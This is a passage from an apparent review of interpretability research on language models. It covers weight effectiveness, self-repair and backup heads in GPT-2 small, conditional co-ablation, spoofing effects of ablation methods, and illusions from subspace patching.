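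They measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of every possible next token, p is the model's probabilities for those tokens, Var_p is the variance of a under those probabilities, and E is the average over about 537 million tokens of text. The result approximates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the weight, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. For a weight w that leads straight to the score of one token j, the formula becomes

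effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p_j × (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity of the source and p_j is the probability of token j. Suppose a source token makes up one in a thousand tokens. A weight of 2 towards a next token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.16 = 0.00032. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000000008. The second weight is twice as large and 40,000 times less effective.

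These formulas account for all three reasons a connection can be idle. If the source is never active when the target is plausible, s² × p_j stays near zero. If other paths outweigh the connection, they keep p_j near zero. For a weight that leads to a feature, *a* includes the feature's influence on the scores, which is zero if nothing uses the feature.

Helpfulness is the ablation effect of a single virtual weight, meaning the average change in loss when researchers ablate it. It is positive if ablation raises the loss. Estimating it reliably takes a great deal of text, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

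### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN" because its three main paths all give "E" a fairly high score. Each path gives its highest score to a different token, which is "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the neuron block.

The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token points to "utions". Anyone reading the model's weights would suppose that it had learned something about "INutions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions". It is also slightly harmful, since any probability it gives to "utions" is taken from tokens that could be right. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness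 instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and "utions" was no longer near the top.

They then removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats, against 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the tokens. Because they removed the weights together, redundancy among those weights can't explain why the loss rose so little. Removing the same number of weights in order of size, smallest first, raised the loss much more.

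Most of the 331 million virtual weights are therefore dispensable as a group, but many help slightly. In a random sample of 7,765, about 48% had positive average helpfulness and 13% had no effect. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the virtual weights carry 90% of the total helpfulness, and that preserving 99% would take about 14%, or tens of millions of weights. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so a moderate effect doesn't show whether a weight helps or harms.

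### When large weights are the useful ones

Large weights aren't always misleading. One feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens. These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective or harmful.

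A small weight can also matter more than a large one. A third feature becomes active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights have little net effect because position signals arriving through attention almost cancel them. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens matter more, because they stop the feature from responding to those tokens.

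*Circuit Insights* (2025) is more optimistic about reading weights and argues that many of the strongest connections between features are meaningful. Its evidence is also mixed. For a feature that responds to the word "all", one strong connection from an earlier feature also appears when the researchers trace the computation on a real prompt. But the tokens with the strongest connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats how to separate intended connections from interference as an open question.

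Signatures based on a feature's activity have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and directly promote similar tokens. Both are active on a prompt asking for the colour of grass, but inhibiting one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect on the answer. This second feature feeds into features for numerical colour codes, and inhibiting it does change the answer when the prompt asks for green's code.

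Anthropic gave a language model ten groups of such lookalike features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.446 when given what activated each feature and which tokens the feature promoted. Adding a list of the later features each feature influences improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic chose these groups because their members looked alike, so signatures are probably more informative for features in general.

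### More induction heads, but not more dependence on them

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to create a signature deliberately. They trained language models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters either on natural text alone or on natural text with short copying exercises, a procedure they call Bi-Induct. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string, its reverse, or one of the two chosen at random. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises displaced some natural text.

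Sabry and Belz looked for induction heads, which copy repeated strings, by giving the trained models new random strings, each repeated once. They measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first. This score depends only on the attention pattern. In the two smaller sizes, the exercises moved induction activity two or three layers earlier and spread it over slightly more heads. At 1 billion parameters the result was the opposite, with the model trained on natural text showing earlier and higher peaks and 12 heads with positive scores against 6, although Sabry and Belz summarise the effect of the exercises as a reliable increase.

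They then ablated the heads with the highest scores by setting their outputs to zero. They describe these as the top 2% in each layer, but no layer had more than 24 heads, so they always removed one head per layer, or 4% to 8% of all heads. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, that the models had to infer from ten examples in the prompt. The change after random ablation is in brackets.

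| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With repeated strings | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed strings | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, ablating the induction heads hurt the naturally trained model most. So in the smaller models, the exercises made induction heads more visible without making the models depend on them more. Removing the heads still lowered accuracy in every model.

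The comparison between training methods is less certain. Removing random heads improved the smallest natural model by 17%, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, the natural model's drop exceeded its random control's by 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 points for the model trained with repeated strings. Training with repeated strings also made the models slightly worse at predicting natural text, so some of the differences may come from training on less natural text.

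### Unused structure and its past

None of these experiments identifies a vestigial component, because none shows that an idle part used to be useful. Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights only in the finished network. Even without checkpoints, though, the training data show that the large, idle and slightly harmful weight between "IN" and "utions" was never useful. Since "utions" never followed "IN", a positive weight between them could only have raised the training loss, whenever it arose.

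The weights from the French feature to Arabic-script tokens, like many of the other ineffective weights, might be leftovers that helped the model earlier in training. The model is a reasonable place to look for leftovers because its developers trained it without weight decay. Finding them would require also measuring how much the weights helped at earlier checkpoints.

The Bi-Induct models come closer to providing a plausible example of a leftover. Sabry and Belz suggest that the early exercises may have produced several induction heads, which then remained as redundant backups after the exercises became rare. Some of those heads could have helped with the exercises and done little since. But the researchers examined only final checkpoints, and the results are equally consistent with the heads sharing the work throughout training or developing their patterns late. Ablating the same heads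 while the exercises were still common would help distinguish these possibilities.

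## Does a zero ablation effect prove that a part is unused?

A zero ablation effect does not prove that a part is unused. Self-repair can hide the loss of a component that supplies much of the answer, and ablating a backup may have an effect only after another component has failed. Researchers found both in one circuit in GPT-2 small, and much of what they know about backups comes from it.

### Mary, John and the name-mover heads

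In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

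Their circuit has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other one. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name-movers, do the last step. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name, and they copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, less than one would expect. They then searched the ablated network for heads that directly affected the answer, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name-movers". Before the ablation, four had behaved much like name-movers, two had copied both names equally and two had favoured John.

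The figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation* show where the lost contribution came from. They break the logit difference into the direct contributions of groups of heads:

| | Intact network | Name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17. The backups therefore account for only about half of the recovery, although the usual summary is that they take over. Some of the rest comes from two heads that normally lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) bases a rival account of self-repair on heads of this kind.

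"Backup" is a loose label for some of the eight heads. All eight are in layers 9 to 11, and a head receives input only from earlier layers, so a backup in layer 9 can't respond when name-movers in layers 9 and 10 are ablated. Its output must be the same with or without the ablation.

### Why one paper reports 5% and another 11%

A fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is 11%, about twice the figure that Wang and colleagues reported. Differences in procedure explain part of the gap. Before any ablation, the logit difference was 3.56 in their experiment and 2.57 in the later one. The model is the same, so the difference probably comes from the sentences. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, while the later experiment used one. The absolute losses are closer than the percentages, at about 0.18 for Wang and colleagues and 0.28 for the later experiment.

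The ablations also differed. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to output and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name comes next. The later experiment set the outputs to zero, which removes both and could do more damage. Neither paper repeats the other's procedure, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. A second experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* found a fall of 0.23, so some of the gap may be variation between experiments.

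Under either procedure, ablation badly understates the name-movers' contribution. In the later experiment, ablating them one at a time caused an average drop of about 0.1, although each directly contributed about 0.8. Ablating the eight backups together caused a drop of 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads caused a drop of 1.30, roughly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Someone who tested these heads individually would conclude that none of them mattered much.

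### Self-repair beyond one task

McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of their 7-billion-parameter model behaved like the name-movers in the smaller model, and called this the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Later neuron blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

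Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text from the training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network overcorrected, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the recovery needed no other component.

Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the network makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If *r* is the old divisor over the new one, then

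change in score = (*r* − 1) × original score + *r* × change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *r* is 1.02 (all invented figures), ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The ablation shows a loss of only 0.21 even though the head contributed 0.5 and no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation changes the divisor most, and for one head in a small Pythia model, this change alone sometimes raised the correct token's score.

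They also traced some self-repair to individual neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons usually accounted for much of this self-repair, but which neurons they were varied from token to token. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

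Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the main ones should still stand out after their effects shrink. This is reasonable for someone looking for the most important parts, but much less reassuring for someone who wants to call a part vestigial. That person is interpreting the smallest effects, where even partial repair can make a small contribution look like none.

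### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six Pythia models on the Mary and John task. In each model, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name, adjusting the ablation to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the logit difference, and measured how much the logit difference actually fell. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the main compensating heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond.

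| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, ablating the heads had no effect or helped slightly, which made them seem useless or harmful. Blocking the responses showed that the heads contributed substantially. In the three largest models, more than half of the removed contribution was missing from the output, so an ordinary ablation would have shown that the heads were useful.

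Gupta and colleagues trace part of the difference to heads that suppress the leading answer. These heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410-million model and 0.2 in the 12-billion model, so the small model has more suppression to lose when it is damaged. Backup heads still matter in the large model, where blocking them alone increased the fall from 0.58 to 0.88. Most of the backup response there came from 34 heads, compared with a single head in the 1-billion model.

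The pattern was similar when they damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in another family, OPT. But size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of the loss, while the similar-sized model that McGrath and colleagues studied restored about 70% in its middle layers, though on a different task and with entire layers ablated. A near-zero effect therefore isn't necessarily trustworthy just because the model is large.

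### Finding backups by ablating twice

Conditional co-ablation is a method for finding components that matter only after others fail. The analyst first specifies a primary set, the components whose loss the backups might cover. In the Mary and John circuit these are the three name-movers, which leaves 141 other heads as candidates. The procedure is then:

1. Run the intact network on 96 sentences and record its scores for every possible next token.
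2. Ablate one candidate, record how the scores change, and restore it. Do this for every candidate.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the scores again as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate in turn and record the change from the new baseline.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

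The size of a change is its variance across the possible next tokens, weighted by the intact network's probabilities. Turner and colleagues halved this quantity to get the effectiveness of a virtual weight. With invented figures, the size for a backup might go from 0.01 to 0.09, a growth of 0.08. It might stay at 0.30 for a head that matters equally in both conditions and at 0 for an irrelevant head, so both have a growth of 0. Subtracting the first size from the second therefore distinguishes a backup from a head that was important all along.

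The paper also proves that measuring single components in the intact network isn't always enough. The proof uses a network in which a primary path pushes the output towards the right answer, and a backup gives the same push only when the primary path is off. An irrelevant component is just as active as the backup but doesn't influence the output.

While the primary path is on, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activity. Slightly adjusting or ablating either one doesn't change the output, so any score based only on these three measurements must rate them equally. Once the primary path is off, ablating the backup makes the answer wrong, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

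This proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that real backups are perfectly dormant. The eight in GPT-2 small contribute a combined 0.57 in the intact network. Reading the weights can also still distinguish the two components in the constructed network, because tracing the connections would show that only one of them can influence the output.

The three name-movers in the primary set might interact with a candidate singly, in pairs or all together. The difference between the candidate's two changes contains the sum of all these interactions, so the analyst doesn't have to test each combination.

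### How well the method works

Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941 on the eight documented backups, meaning that a randomly chosen backup had a 94.1% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. The best standard method that scores heads by ablation or gradients in the intact network reached 0.665. Ranking heads by step 4 alone gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two conditions. The top eight heads included four of the eight backups, and the top twenty included six.

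Two simpler measurements of the intact network did about as well as the new method, so the comparison with 0.665 understates how informative intact networks are. These were how closely the size of a head's output rose and fell with that of the name-movers (0.93) and how strongly the head attended to the right name (0.96). The first requires knowing which heads are the name-movers, and the second what name-movers do. A structural signature can evidently be a good guide when the analyst already understands the circuit.

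Another worry is that the evidence is circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name-movers. The 20 earlier tests largely remove this worry, because the researchers chose the dormant heads in those tests without any such ablation.

The score depends heavily on the choice of primary set. The researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these groups as the primary set, the score averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method was therefore detecting a relation to the name-movers specifically, not a general response to damage.

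To test whether the eight top-ranked heads carried the repair, the researchers ablated the name-movers and froze those eight heads at their intact outputs. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. This is good evidence that the top-ranked heads help repair the behaviour, but weak evidence that they are specifically the backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by the best standard intact-network method reduced the logit difference by 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup.

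Adding the top-ranked heads also made the circuit a better model of the whole network. The researchers measured how differently the circuit and the full network responded to losing the name-movers, a gap they call incompleteness. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with the method's eight top-ranked heads. But heads ranked by step 4 alone lowered it to 0.18 while including only one documented backup, so a circuit can respond much as the network does without containing the right parts.

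Evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the researchers tested four kinds of primary head with three forms of prompt each. Growth correlated positively with separately measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. They also tested induction heads in eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. In all eight, ablating the primary heads and ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating the primary heads and ten random heads. In five, it also did more damage than ablating the primary heads and the next-strongest induction heads. Averaged over model families, the best intact-network method did about as well as conditional co-ablation, which has so far shown a clear advantage only on the name-movers.

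The largest practical limitation is that the analyst must already know the primary set. Knowing part of it can be enough, since the score was still 0.94 with only one name-mover in the set. But adding four unrelated heads to the three name-movers lowered the score to 0.74. Low growth also rules out a candidate only as a backup for that particular set, and if a component looks vestigial, researchers may have no idea what it would be a backup for.

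### Are backups left over from earlier in training?

A backup head could be a former main head that training displaced but didn't remove, which would make it a leftover that can still come back into use. Several other explanations exist, and none of them has decisive support.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) offers some support, since the translation models it studied generally had fewer dispensable components when trained with less dropout. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved the guess, because their model showed the Hydra effect and was trained without dropout. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have helped produce the backups in GPT-2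 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess. An earlier component signals that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply one does so and marks the job as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they found that the backups also start moving names when given the input that the name-movers normally receive. They also point out that the backups sometimes move names in other text. If that is useful there, these heads aren't vestigial, and the Mary and John sentences just don't show what they are useful for.

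Training histories could help decide between these explanations. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked name-movers and other heads through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-moving appeared after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Some heads that performed a function at one stage later performed it weakly or stopped, while the models remained good at the task. Displaced main heads would show the same pattern. But the study's scores measure how heads behave in the intact network at each checkpoint, so they can't show whether a head that stopped performing its function would resume it if the heads that replaced it failed.

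Two other studies come close. Gupta and colleagues examined checkpoints of four Pythia models, but they tracked the suppression heads, not the backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked self-repair of one name-mover during further training of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Self-repair grew steadily and then changed abruptly. The paper suggests that training was adding backups, which would make them new structure rather than old, but it didn't test this.

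No study appears to have followed the backup heads from the start of training, so the link between backups and leftovers is a hypothesis. A direct test would be to ablate the backup heads at successive checkpoints, both with the eventual name-movers in place and with them ablated. Ablating the backups alone should do serious damage early in training and little later on if they are displaced main heads, but little damage at any checkpoint if they developed as spare capacity.

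## Can an ablation produce an effect that the intact network does not have?

An ablation can produce an effect that the intact network does not have, because later parts of the network may respond to the replacement value in ways they never respond to the component's real output. Ablation can therefore make an unused component look important, or make a component that supplies much of the answer look dispensable. The evidence for this comes from language models and toy networks, not from image classifiers.

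### What the stand-in value adds

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to the rest of the network, and only this part of the harm reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the value that replaces the component's output. This information may make the network treat one input as another, or give later parts of the network a mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

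Zero ablation creates a spurious effect when zero is an unusual output for the component. Suppose a vestigial head outputs 2 on every input and later layers have adapted by subtracting 2. The head carries no information about the input, but setting its output to zero leaves the later layers with an error of −2 every time. Mean ablation replaces the output with its mean, which is also 2, so it correctly shows no effect.

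Mean ablation can also insert a value that the component never produces. If a head outputs 5 on questions and −5 on statements, its mean may be close to 0. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's output from another input, but that output may conflict with the other components, for example by signalling a question while they signal a statement. If both inputs are questions, resampling may change nothing.

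An intervention can still put a network in an unnatural state when it sets each unit to a value that occurs naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) imagine two units whose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

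An intervention that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also switch on a unit that is otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which one hidden unit adds the first two inputs, subtracts the last two and outputs zero if the total is negative. This unit is silent on all four of the network's natural states. To turn class B into class A, they added the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0). The silent unit's total became 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and this unit alone flipped the decision to class A. Judging by the output, the intervention appears to reproduce how the network recognises class A, but the network never uses that unit to do so.

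The stand-in value can also hide a component's contribution. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares ablation with patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a chosen second input. In his simplified model, removing a component changes the network's output by that component's level on the current input, while patching changes it by the difference between the component's levels on the two inputs. Either change can be large when the other is small.

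Suppose the sign of a total decides the answer, and two components each add +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. The total on B is −1. Zeroing either component leaves −0.5 and the same answer, but replacing either component's value with its value on A changes the total to 0.5 and flips the answer. Zero ablation makes each component look dispensable, much as self-repair would, although neither reacts to the other.

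### Choosing the constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with whichever constant keeps the network closest to its intact predictions:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(output with the component fixed at a, intact output)]

Here L is the loss and E is the average over the task's inputs. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the component's mean.

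No replacement value chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than the optimal constant. Resample ablation, for instance, averages the harm from many constants, and that average can't be lower than the harm from the best one. If zero, mean or resample ablation does more harm than the optimal constant, the extra harm must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence that has different names. Because most of the sentence stays the same, the substituted output should be more compatible with the rest of the network. But researchers can't construct such sentence pairs for every task.

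| Method | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the zero-ablation effect and 67% of the mean-ablation effect. A component with a modest effect under either method may contribute very little. The leftover head that always outputs 2 would score exactly zero under optimal ablation.

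Optimal ablation leaves some problems. Sometimes no constant is completely neutral, so some spoofing remains. Later components can still react to the constant, so self-repair can hide a loss. And because Li and Janson compare the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's instead of with the right answers, a harmful component can get a positive score, as a useful one can.

### Stand-in values as doses

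*Every Ablation Is a Dose* places all these stand-in values on one scale. In its main experiments, a language model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

A core neuron's outputs on the two statements define the scale. Its normal output on the current statement is a dose of +1, its output on the partner is −1, and the midpoint, where the signal is gone, is 0. For any other value,

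dose = (stand-in value − midpoint) / (half the difference between the two outputs)

Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner (invented numbers). The midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 2, so setting the output to x gives a dose of (x − 4)/2. For the true statement, a dose of 0 would remove the signal and −1 would invert it. Zero ablation gives −2, twice as far from 0 as inversion. Mean ablation with an average output of 4.4 gives 0.2. Resampling the output from another statement gives a dose near +1 if that statement is true and near −1 if it is false.

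An ordinary ablation gives different inputs different doses, and the researcher doesn't choose them. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but if a neuron's outputs on two partner statements are nearly equal, a mean even slightly off their midpoint gives a large dose. Some doses in the experiments reached 5.1 in absolute value. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave one name-mover head a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for another name-mover head.

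The researchers then measured how the dose to the core changes the contribution of later units. They define a unit's contribution as the fall in the model's preference for the right verdict when the unit receives the output it would have on the partner statement, in the same altered network. Their proposed law is

E = own + gain × dose

where E is the contribution, *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and *gain* is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. For a unit with an own value of −0.1 and a gain of −0.3 (again invented), the law gives:

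| Dose to the core | State of the signal | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | intact | −0.40 |
| +0.5 | half removed | −0.25 |
| 0 | removed | −0.10 |
| −1 | inverted | +0.20 |

In the intact network, this unit lowers the preference for the right verdict by 0.40. Without the core's signal, the unit lowers that preference by only 0.10, so the output recovers 0.30. An ablation study would record this as self-repair, although the unit still follows the same rule.

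The researchers tested the law in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They chose units, mostly single neurons, whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of these units, and 68 of those followed the law with a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative in 52 and positive in 16. The paper features one negative-gain unit from each model, and all four also had negative own values. Removing the core's signal therefore weakened their push against the right verdict but did not reverse it. They began to push toward the right verdict only at doses below zero.

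To check the law, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve could do well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, weighted by the precision of the measurements. Beyond −1 the responses flattened. The evidence supports a smooth, roughly straight response only within the natural range.

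In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the dose to two of the three name-movers on the Mary and John task. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative gains. The largest gain, −0.89, belongs to a head already known for suppressing the leading answer, and the next largest is −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the strongest suppression head.

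The count of seven depends somewhat on which doses are included in the fit. When the researchers left out the intact dose, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and the fit newly included a head that comes too early in the network for the name-movers to influence.

### Is a backup recruited or released?

Most earlier work on self-repair describes recruitment, in which a dormant part becomes active because the main part has failed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues for release, in which a part always opposes the main signal but opposes it less as the signal shrinks.

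Intermediate doses can help distinguish recruitment by a switch from release in proportion to the lost signal. Suppose a later part's contribution rises by 0.30 between a dose of +1 and a dose of 0. If a switch recruits the part, the rise at +0.5 should be either 0 or the full 0.30, depending on whether the switch has flipped. If the release is proportional, the rise should be 0.15. The roughly linear dose responses in the experiments count against a sharp switch in the units tested.

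However, recruitment can be gradual. A part with an own value of 0.3 and a gain of −0.3 contributes nothing at +1, 0.15 at +0.5 and 0.30 at 0. It follows the law, yet it looks dormant in the intact network and helps after an ablation. A part with a negative gain therefore opposed the right answer in the intact network only if its contribution at +1 was also negative.

Averaging could also make a switch look gradual. Each fitted point is an average over 478 to 598 statement pairs, depending on the model, or 300 sentence pairs in GPT-2 small. If a part switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, its average contribution would still rise smoothly. Plotting the response for individual pairs would help rule this out.

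The two readings, release and recruitment, also rest largely on different evidence. The main dose experiments concern small units researchers selected for their connection to words about truth. The case for recruitment comes from heads that move names, whole layers during factual recall, and single heads on ordinary text. The evidence overlaps directly only in GPT-2 small, where both readings may be partly right. Release describes the strongest suppression head well but the backups less well, because the backups as a group already pushed directly towards the right name before the ablation and pushed harder afterwards.

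Conditional co-ablation searches for backups by looking for heads whose effect grows after the main heads fail, so it would tend to miss a head whose opposition merely shrinks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also concedes that its results don't rule out parts that are unresponsive in the intact network and become active only after damage.

### Driving a silent pathway

In subspace patching, researchers choose a direction (a fixed mixture of a component's units) and replace only the activity along that direction with the activity from a second input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this can activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

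In its three-unit toy network, the unread, silent and working units hold 1, 0 and 1 for an input of 1, and 5, 0 and 5 for an input of 5. The output is twice the silent unit plus the working unit, so it normally equals the input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches from 5 along the direction that mixes the unread and silent units equally. The unread unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to each of the two units. The unread unit now holds 3 and the silent unit 2, while the working unit still holds 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the working unit. The direction seems to carry the input, although neither of its units affects the output in normal use.

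The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the Mary and John task, some heads pass on which name came first, and later heads use that information. The neuron block in layer 8 lies between them, but the original circuit study found no significant contribution from it. The researchers trained one direction in this block and another in the residual stream after layer 8, so that patching either one would change the answer. If patching reduces the correct name's lead by more than 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

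| What the researchers replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Trained direction in the neuron block | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% |
| Whole neuron block | −8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part name-movers don't read | 127.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |

The direction in the neuron block depended heavily on activity that has no effect on the rest of the network. The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity don't affect its output. The researchers call the result an illusion, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Such a direction can therefore exist even if training built nothing in the block.

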